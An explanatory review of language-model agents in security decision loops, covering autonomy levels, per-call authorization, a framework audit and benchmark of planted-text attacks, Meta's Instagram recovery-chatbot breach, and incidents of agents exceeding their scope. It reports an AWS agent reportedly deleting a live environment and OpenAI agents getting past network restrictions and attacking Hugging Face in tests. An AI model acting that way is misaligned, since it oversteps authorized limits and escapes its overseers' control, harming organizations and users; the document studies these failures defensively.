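# Language-model agents in security decision loops: the risks of delegating authority over identity, access and infrastructure

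## What it means to put a language-model agent in a security decision loop

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out and reads the result. Organizations have begun to use these agents in the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches their computer systems for signs of attack and responds to what it finds. The agent joins a decision loop, the repeating cycle of observing evidence, deciding, acting and checking the result. Human analysts used to run this loop with help from simpler software. When an agent runs part of it, a model's output can lock an employee out of her account, widen someone's permissions or cut a server off from the network.

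A language model by itself takes one prompt and returns one response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, distinguishes an agent by its loop, in which it observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before the next step. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "disable account X", and the software around it, which holds the credentials, makes the change.

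Researchers and vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Nie and colleagues found it applied both to a single model with a few tools and to teams of models with planners, critics and shared memory. They also point out that an agent that summarizes alerts carries a different risk from one that changes access-control policies.

### One suspicious sign-in

Suppose that at 2:14 a.m. someone signs in to a finance employee's account from a country where she has never worked, forty minutes after a sign-in from her home city. Detection software raises an alert, which requires no language model. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, a Daily.Entra.News page that tracks Microsoft's documentation, quotes the company's examples of high-risk sign-ins: highly abnormal travel, password spraying (trying a few common passwords against many accounts) and token replay (reusing stolen proof of an earlier sign-in).

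The agent starts from the alert and gathers evidence through tool calls. It requests the account's recent sign-ins, the device, the second-factor result and any changes to the mailbox. Each result goes into the model's input and affects the next request. Say the device is new, the second factor succeeded, and four minutes later someone created a rule that forwards every message containing "invoice" to an outside address. The agent then searches the help desk's tickets and finds one where the employee mentions a trip abroad.

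The ticket is consistent with an employee who is travelling, but the forwarding rule is consistent with a thief who tricked her into giving up her credentials. The model weighs the two explanations and treats the case as credential theft. It issues a tool call that names the account and the action, "suspend". Software processes the call and returns a result, such as "success" or "insufficient permission", which the agent uses to choose its next step. A suspension can leave the intruder's existing sessions running, so the agent may end those, delete the forwarding rule and look for the same outside address in other mailboxes. It may instead hand the case to an analyst.

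At the end of the loop, the agent gets little evidence about whether it made the right decision. Suspending the account stops the strange sign-ins from getting through, whether the person abroad was a thief or the employee. The tool's "success" confirms only that the suspension took effect. The agent can find out whether the suspension was right only from another source, such as a call from the employee.

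Microsoft's documentation describes a product that covers the first half of this loop, the Identity Risk Management Agent in Entra, the company's service for managing accounts and sign-ins. The agent looks for users newly marked as at risk, examines their risky sign-ins, summarizes the risk factors and recommends a remedy. One run covers up to 100 users and takes 10 to 15 minutes, and an administrator cannot stop or pause it. The stages run in a fixed order, so the model's discretion is mostly limited to interpreting the evidence and choosing what to recommend, which makes the product a borderline agent by a strict definition.

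### Identity, access and infrastructure

These security decisions fall into three fields. Identity concerns proving who someone is, including account recovery for people who have lost a password or phone. A typical agent action is to force a password reset on an account that looks stolen.

Access decisions grant or revoke permissions, which determine what a person or program may do after proving its identity. Microsoft's Access Review Agent collects information about whether people still need their permissions, then saves a recommendation and justification for the human reviewer.

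Infrastructure covers system configuration, software deployment and containment (limiting an intrusion). An agent might isolate an infected laptop from the network or undo a faulty firewall change. Microsoft's Application Lifecycle Management Agent, still in preview, falls between access and infrastructure because its credentials let it create and disable applications in a company's directory.

One action can belong to two fields. Suspending the finance account, for example, is an identity decision that also serves as containment. The fields differ more in the consequences of an error. An unneeded password reset may take up an employee's morning, while a reset granted to an impostor gives the impostor control of the account. Disabling the wrong application can stop every process that signs in through it.

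### From written playbooks to chosen steps

Automation in the SOC is older than language models. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) products collect alerts from many security tools and respond to some of them without a human. Staff write a playbook in advance, and the software follows it. For the sign-in above, a playbook might suspend the account and open a ticket if two sign-ins are too far apart for someone to have flown between them in the time available and neither came through the company's own network.

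Such a rule is crude. It does not take the help-desk ticket into account, because nobody wrote a condition for it, and it locks out every employee whose phone connects through a foreign carrier. But the same input always produces the same action, and an auditor can read the playbook and list everything the system may do, including its mistakes.

Language models relax that constraint. According to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), earlier agents relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, whereas a language model lets an agent adapt to varied situations without extensive retraining. In the SOC, the agent can use unstructured evidence such as emails, tickets and chat messages, which make up much of what a human analyst consults. It can also choose its own steps, so it may still be able to handle a case that no playbook author foresaw.

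An agent's tools limit what it can do in a single step, but nobody has listed the sequences of steps it might take. An agent with ten tools that takes six steps can follow any of one million paths (10⁶), before counting the arguments to each tool, such as which account, which machine and for how long. A SOAR playbook built on the same ten tools might contain a dozen paths, so its developers could test every one, but testers of the agent can only test a sample. The unstructured evidence the agent reads is also a risk, because an attacker may have written some of it. The agent can then become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that acts for someone who lacks it.

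Research has so far put more effort into making agents capable than into limiting what they may do. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and concluded that the field has built agents "able to act", but that nobody has yet set bounds on their authority and outsiders cannot yet audit their behavior. Their conclusion applies to the academic literature, much of which concerns finding and fixing software flaws. Commercial products may have controls that the papers lack.

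Vendors are also blending the two designs. In October 2026 Microsoft announced "Playbooks" for Project Perception, its system of security agents. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026), playbooks define desired security outcomes and coordinate protective actions. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, written after the product's launch in November, describes them as coordinated steps that can start when an incident meets conditions set by the customer. An auditor can inspect a list of steps beforehand, but a stated outcome leaves at least some of the steps for the agent to choose.

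### Recommending, deciding and executing

"The agent handles suspicious sign-ins" can describe very different arrangements. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers a way to distinguish them. It divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to fully.

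In a security operations center, an agent recommends when it analyzes the evidence and proposes an action, but someone else can choose a different one. It decides when its choice is final, and it executes when it carries out a choice, whoever made it. Two Microsoft agents share these roles with people. The Access Review Agent recommends, and the final decision is submitted under the human reviewer's identity. Another agent, which works on sign-in rules, can file its proposal as a change request in the ticketing system ServiceNow, wait for a person to approve it, and then implement the change itself.

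Marketing often blurs the distinction between analysing an incident and acting on it. Digital Magazin's *Microsoft Defender KI-Agent, Cybersicherheit-Automation*, a German trade-press article of July 2026, argues that autonomous analysis does not imply autonomous remediation. Its example is Microsoft's Security Analyst Agent, which investigates incidents and ranks its findings but does not lock accounts or isolate parts of a network on its own.

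The objection holds for accounts and networks, but an agent can make a consequential decision without changing anything. The same article describes a companion product, the Security Alert Triage Agent, that classifies and filters alerts before they reach a human. If it marks the 2:14 a.m. alert as harmless and no analyst checks it again, the agent's decision stands and the intruder goes unchallenged.

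Parasuraman and colleagues grade the automation of decisions and actions on a ten-level scale. The computer offers no help at the lowest level and acts without involving the human at the highest. Four broader levels are enough for security agents.

| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | If no human responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Presents findings and a recommended action | Nothing changes |
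| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and executes it once a human consents | Nothing changes |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces an action and executes it unless a human objects in time | The action goes ahead |
| Acts alone | Executes the action, then informs a human or only keeps a record | The action has already happened |

"Acts after approval" corresponds to level 5 of the original ten and "acts unless vetoed" to level 6. The largest practical change comes between these two levels, because at level 6 the agent acts even if nobody responds. A small company may have nobody on duty at 2:14 a.m. on a Sunday. An agent that needs approval then leaves the intruder in the mailbox until Monday, while one that acts unless vetoed suspends the account, whether or not that is the right decision.

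### What companies have deployed in 2026

Microsoft's Identity Risk Management Agent is a relatively cautious design that only advises. Microsoft lists only read permissions for it, covering risk detections, logs and user information. An administrator must approve every suggestion, and the preview version does not support automatic remediation. Customers can store a preferred remedy in the agent's memory, but this changes only its future recommendations. Microsoft warns that the agent's summaries and recommendations may be incomplete or incorrect.

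The Conditional Access Optimization Agent is harder to place, since its level depends on whether an action immediately affects users. Conditional Access is the part of Entra that holds the rules for signing in, such as requiring everyone to pass a second-factor check. Every 24 hours, the agent looks for users and applications that the rules don't cover. By default it creates new policies on its own, but only in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have done and blocks nobody. The agent needs an administrator's explicit approval to change existing policies.

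Turning a new policy on is the riskier moment, because a badly written rule can lock out a whole workforce. Microsoft spreads the rollout over five phases, from small, low-risk groups to large ones. In December 2025 it let administrators choose automatic execution, a form of action unless vetoed. Once a person had accepted the plan, the agent moved from phase to phase on a schedule unless someone paused it. By June 2026, Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* described a procedure in which the administrator advances each phase manually, which is one level lower on the scale.

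Both versions kept an automatic safeguard. If the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, the rollout pauses immediately and Entra returns the policy to report-only mode. This catches large mistakes, but in a phase with 5,000 sign-ins, the policy could block 500 without triggering a pause. The percentage also does not distinguish blocked intruders from blocked employees.

The same agent has more freedom in campaigns that move staff from passwords to passkeys, which are sign-in credentials stored on a device. Microsoft says the agent advances users as they meet the prerequisites and enforces policies once those users are ready. An administrator has to enable the feature first.

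Blackpoint Cyber is a security company that sells through firms that manage other companies' computers. Its July 2026 announcement, *The Clock Is Ticking*, describes an "AI SOC Agent" that can act alone on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. A machine-learning filter separates likely threats from noise, and the agent acts only when its confidence passes a threshold for a known pattern, such as a suspicious login or inbox rule. It then suspends the account, forces a password reset, disrupts active sessions and logs its reasoning. Cases below the threshold go to a human analyst. On the finance account above, the agent could finish the second half of the loop before anyone in the company knew of the alert.

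Blackpoint justifies this autonomy by speed, claiming that containment takes under two minutes on average and as little as 21 seconds. The company has not published how it measured these figures, and its announcement gives no rate of wrongful suspensions, which a buyer would need to judge whether the speed justifies the errors. Blackpoint says it ran the model beside human analysts until its recommendations consistently matched theirs, but not how often they had to match. Descriptions of the training data are also inconsistent, with the announcement citing millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches, and Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* citing nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

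It is also uncertain whether a language model chooses Blackpoint's actions. The company refers to "AI" throughout and describes a model trained on its analysts' decisions, which would fit a conventional classifier that triggers a fixed response. Blackpoint's product therefore has the weakest claim of these products to be a language-model agent, although it has the most freedom to act. Microsoft's Identity Risk Management Agent has the clearest claim, because its documentation states that it uses a large language model, but it only advises.

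Newer products leave the level of autonomy partly to the customer. Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which watch over other agents, can "recommend or apply containment measures", while people keep control of consequential decisions. In Microsoft Perception, whose alert-triage and investigation agents became generally available in November 2026, security teams decide which actions need approval, though high-impact actions always do. This safeguard depends on how "high-impact" is defined, because even suspending one account can have serious effects if it belongs to the only administrator on duty.

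## What authority an agent holds, and who decides each action

An agent's level of autonomy determines whether a human can stop an action before it happens. The actions it can take depend on its delegated authority, which is the power to act on an organization's behalf that it receives through its credentials and tools. Two agents may both act alone, yet one can suspend a single employee's account while the other can delete the company's whole directory.

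### Tools, credentials and authorization

A phrase such as "the agent has access to Entra" runs together three things that an organization sets separately and can get wrong separately.

An agent's tools are the functions that the surrounding software offers to the model. An agent without a "delete account" tool cannot request a deletion directly, but a broader tool, such as one that runs any command, may still let it delete accounts.

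The agent's credentials are the keys, tokens and roles its tools use to sign in to other systems, and they determine which requests those systems accept. The "suspend" tool in the finance-account case might run under a role that can suspend anyone in the company, including administrators.

Authorization is the decision whether a specific requester may perform a specific action on a specific object at a given time. An agent's role and list of tools do not determine whether it may, for example, suspend a particular employee's account at 2:14 a.m., given the activity on that account. To decide each case, an organization needs per-call authorization, which checks each tool call, with its arguments and context, before it runs.

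| Layer | Who usually sets it | When it takes effect | In the finance-account case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The developer who builds the agent | When the agent starts | The agent has a "suspend" tool |
| Credentials | The administrator who assigns the role | When a tool contacts another system | The role can suspend any account |
| Per-call authorization | The staff who write the policy | Before each tool call runs | The policy permits suspension only while the account has an open high-risk alert, and never for the last active administrator |

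A missing third layer may go unnoticed for months, because ordinary requests succeed with or without it. Even with the layer in place, the agent can still be wrong. If the finance employee really is travelling, the suspension passes every check in the table but still locks her out.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles that include least privilege and complete mediation. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents and attacks. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may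 have changed since.

Least privilege is easy to apply to an agent with a narrow job, such as Microsoft's Identity Risk Management Agent, which needs only permission to read. It is harder with an agent that investigates and contains intrusions. An administrator who cannot predict that agent's steps will tend to grant privileges for every step it might take, including privileges the agent does not need in most cases. Security then depends more on complete mediation, which means checking that each access is authorized.

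Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a compiler at a timesharing company overwrote a file that its user had no right to touch. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. The user gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

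No component had malfunctioned. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own for the statistics and the user's for the output, and it had no means of stating which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. A user could then pass the compiler only those files that the user could already write. (Writers on agents now use "capability" more loosely, often for a tool that the agent can reach, which is nearly the opposite of what Hardy wanted.)

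A language-model agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler because it can take account names, amounts and addresses from any email, ticket or web page in its input, while the compiler took a file name from one fixed place in a command.

### An audit of three agent frameworks

Developers usually connect a model to its tools through a framework, a library that receives the model's tool call and runs the matching function. If the framework omits a check, every product built on it also lacks that check unless its developers add it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for that check in three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

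He read specific versions of the three frameworks' public source code to check whether each framework compares a tool call's actual argument values with a policy before running the call, and refuses by default. All three let developers limit the available tools or actions, but none makes this comparison by default.

By default, LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the format of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these are not a mandatory veto. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on keys with restricted scope, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address that the model supplied. Checking the format of these values does not help much, because a check that can reject a payout account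 number with a missing character will still accept a thief's account number in the right form.

Mellafe Zuvic then demonstrated the gap on a mock payment system. He set the model's output in advance to a call that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default path executed the call. ScopeGate, a control he had written, refused the identical call because the new account was not on the approved list.

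He wrote the bad call by hand, so the demonstration shows what happens after a model goes wrong but not how often models do. To estimate that frequency, he uses his own companion benchmark of 27 models, in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%. Rates varied widely within each group. One flagship model never attempted the action, and two of the cheaper models always did. The benchmark measured attempts in a sandbox, using one author's single-turn scenarios, and the comparison of the two averages has no confidence interval.

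ScopeGate checks each tool call without using a language model. It first checks that the tool appears in a policy written by the operator. It then checks that restricted arguments, such as a destination account, are on a list of approved values, and that any sum of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling. For actions that change something, it can also require a trusted key that prevents the same action from running twice. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. Mellafe Zuvic insists that nothing in the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that can corrupt a call could then also corrupt the rule used to check it.

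ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it. A second model attacked it over 40 rounds, reading the reason for each refusal, and all 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. An earlier version let through a call whose amount was the special value "not a number", because it rejected only amounts greater than the ceiling and "not a number" is not greater than anything.

Mellafe Zuvic built both ScopeGate and its tests, so attacks designed by someone else would be stronger evidence than more of his own. The evidence on wrongful refusals is even weaker. ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate calls from two models, but even if those calls were a random sample of real use, a gate that wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls would still pass all ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A security team would need a much tighter bound on that rate before requiring containment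 actions to pass through such a gate, because a wrongful refusal there leaves an intruder in place.

The framework developers can reasonably reply that a general library cannot know which payout account belongs to which merchant. Mellafe Zuvic accepts part of this. He reports no specific vulnerability, calls the findings candidates for hardening, and notes that he could not inspect whatever Stripe's remote server adds. The default remains in dispute. A framework could ship with an empty policy that refuses every consequential call until the developer fills it in, but the tool would then do nothing when first installed.

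Identity work also makes the policy harder to write. A merchant has one correct payout account, but a containment agent may have good reason to suspend any of ten thousand employee accounts. The policy then has to depend on circumstances, such as an open alert on the account, and an attacker who can trigger alerts can create those circumstances.

### Fixed permissions and changing beliefs

A list of approved values stays the same whether the agent's investigation is going well or badly. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) call this the trust-authorization mismatch and consider it the central weakness of current designs.

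In ordinary systems, Shi and colleagues argue, a program proves its identity, then receives and keeps a fixed set of privileges, on the assumption that it will do what its code prescribes. An agent's behavior depends instead on text it collects during the task, some of which may be wrong, out of date or planted. Its conclusions can therefore become unreliable partway through the task while its privileges stay the same. Their example is an agent with permission to read email, which can use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

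In the finance-account case, the agent's "belief" (its working picture of the situation) is that a thief has the credentials. The agent has the same permission to suspend the account whether that belief rests on sign-in logs that no outsider can edit or on a help-desk ticket that the intruder typed.

Shi and colleagues propose permissions that vary with the evidence. Before each action, software would compute a safety margin:

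SMR = T / R

The trust capacity, T, is the product of two scores, one for the reliability of the agent's beliefs and one for the reliability of its plan. The belief score is itself the product of how trustworthy the data's source is, how certain the model is, and how consistent its conclusions are over repeated reasoning. The risk, R, is the highest of three scores, which rate how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The agent acts alone above an upper threshold and asks a person between that threshold and a lower one. The system refuses the action below the lower threshold.

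The paper's worked example is a phone assistant that, according to press reports it cites, got users' accounts frozen in December 2025 by tapping through ticket sales at inhuman speed. The example assigns 1.0 to the user's instruction, 0.9 to the plan, 0.2 to the robotic tapping and 0.9 to the risk. The margin is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2, so the system blocks the taps.

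The example is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect tapping score of 1.0 would give a margin of only 1.0. That is below the threshold, so the agent still could not have bought the ticket alone. No trust score can exceed 1, so any action with a risk above about 0.83 needs human consent or fails, however good the evidence. That may be a sensible rule for dangerous actions, but in that range the trust score determines only whether the system asks for consent or refuses. The scores in the example were also chosen by hand, and a deployed system would have to estimate them.

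They support the case against fixed permissions with a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. A gate at the tool call does not need that prediction, because it can block the forbidden action when the request arrives. The narrower problem with fixed permissions is that they cannot distinguish a good use of a permitted action from a bad one, as in the email example.

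Shi and colleagues disagree with Mellafe Zuvic about whether an agent's permissions should depend partly on the model's certainty. Part of the trust score comes from the model, since the software estimates certainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. Convincing planted evidence will tend to raise that certainty, and by Mellafe Zuvic's standard no such number should influence a permission. The objection doesn't apply to the score for the data's source if ordinary software labels each item as it arrives. An agent could then keep its power to suspend accounts when its evidence comes from protected logs, but lose it when it relies on a ticket that anyone could have written.

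Few of the defenses in the survey act at this point. Its table lists several countermeasures for corrupted beliefs and plans, but for permissions it has only a note that policy addresses them. The survey gives three different counts of the papers it reviewed, from 81 to more than 200, so its coverage of the literature is hard to judge.

### Instagram's account recovery

In March 2026 Meta extended an AI support assistant to all accounts on Facebook and Instagram. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* reported that the assistant could reset passwords and carry out other account maintenance. Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions" on its product page. Account recovery is an unusually dangerous power to delegate because it exists to let in people who cannot pass the normal checks.

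Outsiders used the recovery system to take over accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account and those of the retailer Sephora and a senior Space Force official, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). The system accepted an email address from the person asking for help and treated it as the account owner's. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, blocked the final step of the takeover on accounts that used it.

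Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says the breach occurred on April 17, was discovered on May 31 and affected 20,225 people. That figure probably includes some rightful owners who were recovering their own accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool for this purpose. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) applies the same caveat to the national total, but also calls that total a minimum.

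*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (The Star, 2026) reports that internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times list roughly 34,000 affected accounts, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 lost their usernames. The number breached is close to the Maine figure, so the two sets of numbers may well be compatible, with the larger one including attempts that fell short of a takeover.

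Meta denies that the AI tool was at fault. In the Nebraska letter, the company wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a separate code path had failed, because of a bug, to verify that the address matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to strangers instead of rejecting their requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports this denial alongside the company's statement at the March launch that it was "rigorously testing" these systems.

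Critics blame Meta's decision to delegate authority to the model. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could skip ahead through the entire recovery process. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, expects Meta to have blocked this trick, but argues that nobody can block the whole class of such tricks and that these chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

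Westnedge and Meta disagree less than they appear to. If the code path failed as Meta describes, a plain web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links to the same strangers, so the fault did not require a language model. But the missing comparison was the per-call authorization that should have run before the chatbot could trigger a password reset. Hardy's compiler also "functioned as intended", despite misusing its authority. An organization that gives a program the power to reset any account delegates that power together with whatever checks surround it, so the delegation is unsound if a necessary check is missing, even if that check belongs to a separate component.

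Experts cited by Reuters called the attack prompt injection, in which planted text acts as an instruction to the model. Willison thought it hardly qualified, and his reading fits Meta's account better, because the impostors addressed the chatbot as ordinary users and asked for a service it was built to provide. A rule that sends reset links only to addresses already on file would have stopped them whatever they told the chatbot, but training the model to resist hidden instructions might not have. Meta has promised to fix the address check before it relaunches the tool.

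Schneier's objection still applies after that repair when people have lost both their email account and their phone, so no address on file can reach them. The organization must then either refuse a genuine owner or rely on a judgment of weaker evidence, because a fixed rule about email addresses can't settle the case. Schneier doubts that a chatbot should be trusted with that judgment. Human support staff also fall for impostors, but they do so one case at a time, whereas anyone who finds a flaw in an automated system can exploit it at any hour, as Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out.

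Meta's letter does not establish how much the language model decided, since "AI-assisted" could describe a model that chose each step or one that only collected details for a fixed procedure.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

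Amazon called the report inaccurate and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false".

Does an access-control error rule out the agent's choice as a cause? Amazon's reasoning starts from the premise that someone misconfigured a role, which let its holder do more than intended. There is little reason to doubt this, since Amazon is in the best position to know. The newspaper's account also depends on it, because an agent can delete an environment only if its credentials allow the deletion.

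Amazon's next premise is that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool, AI-powered or not, or through manual action. The role did allow that, but its users may not have been equally likely to cause the problem. To use invented numbers, if an engineer who holds the role wrongly deletes a live environment once in 10,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 500, handing the work to the agent makes such outages twenty times as frequent. Amazon published no rates of this kind.

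Amazon's conclusion, "not AI", follows from these premises only if the access error rules out any other cause. Amazon does not state this assumption, and it is false, because an event can depend on several conditions at once. On the Financial Times's account, the outage would not have happened if the role had been correctly limited, or if the agent had decided to repair the environment in place. The access error and the agent's decision were therefore both necessary for the outage.

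Other facts could clear the agent of blame. An engineer might have ordered the deletion, or it might have been standard procedure that any competent person would have followed. The deletion might never have happened, or might not have contributed to the interruption. Amazon asserts none of these in its reply, which does not name Kiro or address the reported choice.

The company's position is stronger as advice about what to fix than as an explanation of what caused the outage. Engineers looking for a root cause often pick the factor they can control. An administrator can set a role exactly, but nobody can guarantee a model's next choice. On that view, the outage is a failure of least privilege, which exists to limit the damage when an agent chooses badly. This is a good reason to fix the role first, but it does not show that the agent's choice played no part.

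Amazon added safeguards that went beyond the role, which it had named as the cause. They include mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Peer review gives a second person the chance to stop a bad decision, whether an engineer or an agent made it.

### Agents that exceeded their scope unprompted

Unlike Instagram's recovery system, which an impostor misused, some agents in 2026 went beyond their assignments without anyone urging them to. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its own agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a July evaluation. In September, it reported that another agent had got past network restrictions during a training run. Later that month, Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within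 its authorized scope in internal tests. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram*, cites an earlier report in The Information that an in-house agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to people without authorization.

OpenAI's cases come from tests and training, and some were designed to elicit hacking, so they don't show how often agents on a security team would behave this way. They still matter for how an organization defines an agent's "scope". An instruction such as "work only on this server" is text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. If the agent's credential works on only one server, that limit applies whether or not the model follows the instruction.

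Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check at the tool call treats a forbidden request the same way whether planted text or tampering with the model produced it. The same reasoning holds for an agent that overreaches on its own. The check applies only to calls that pass through it, and an agent with a general-purpose command tool and an open network connection may find a route that the policy doesn't cover.

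## Error rates when decisions are probabilistic

Even an agent that stays within its authority will sometimes suspend an innocent employee or fail to stop an intruder. How often this happens depends on the model, how rare attacks are, how many steps an investigation takes and what happens when the model is unsure.

### Why the same case can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "suspend" a probability of 70% and "escalate" 30%, it will suspend the account in about seven runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely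 one.

An agent makes many sampled decisions in one case, and each affects the next. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that probe software for weaknesses, reports that two customers scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings from the same model version. It also shows that if a run contains L sampled decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, two whole runs match with a probability of at most κ^L. With κ at 0.98 and 40 decisions, that upper limit is 45%.

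In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Vague requests lowered the similarity of arguments to 0.52. Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict failure. That is plausible for a search phrased in two ways, but if the argument to a "suspend" tool varies, the agent could suspend the wrong person's account.

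Setting the temperature to 0 does not make an agent's results repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each agent on the same tasks, in which temperature 0 never reduced the variation in scores. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0 (20.4%) than at temperature 1 (31.4%).

Part of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes together. This small difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.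 The rest of the answer then differed too.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together). One model's accuracy had a standard deviation across these setups of 9 percentage points on a 30-problem mathematics competition and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of this variation.

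Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an AI company, reports that commercial model services give varying answers even at temperature 0. According to msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and received 80 different outputs. Willison (2025) quotes the post's explanation, which is that batch size changes with server load. Customers of a hosted model do not control that load, so the verdict on a sign-in could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

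The input may also change. Yagubyan cites earlier experiments in which superficial changes to a prompt's format, or to the order of its examples, altered the results considerably. In an investigation, the order of the evidence may depend on which log search finishes first. Providers also update their models, so an agent's verdicts can change suddenly even if the company using it has changed nothing. *ContractBench* (2026), a test of agents, fixed the exact model version to prevent this. Even so, eight of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs, while the other 25 were practically deterministic. An average repeatability score can therefore hide a small group of cases in which the verdict is close to random.

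### Repeatable errors

Making an agent's answers to the same case more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, reports six runs of GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions about long conversations. Scores ranged from 77.9% to 78.7%, so the system failed on more than a fifth of the questions in every run, though the totals don't show whether it failed on the same ones. Similarly, in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), a Gemini model extracted the names of attack campaigns from reports, and its precision and recall stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 over repeated runs.

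Running an agent several times and taking the majority verdict helps only when each run is more likely to be right than wrong. If the runs are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, but if each is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 22% of the time.

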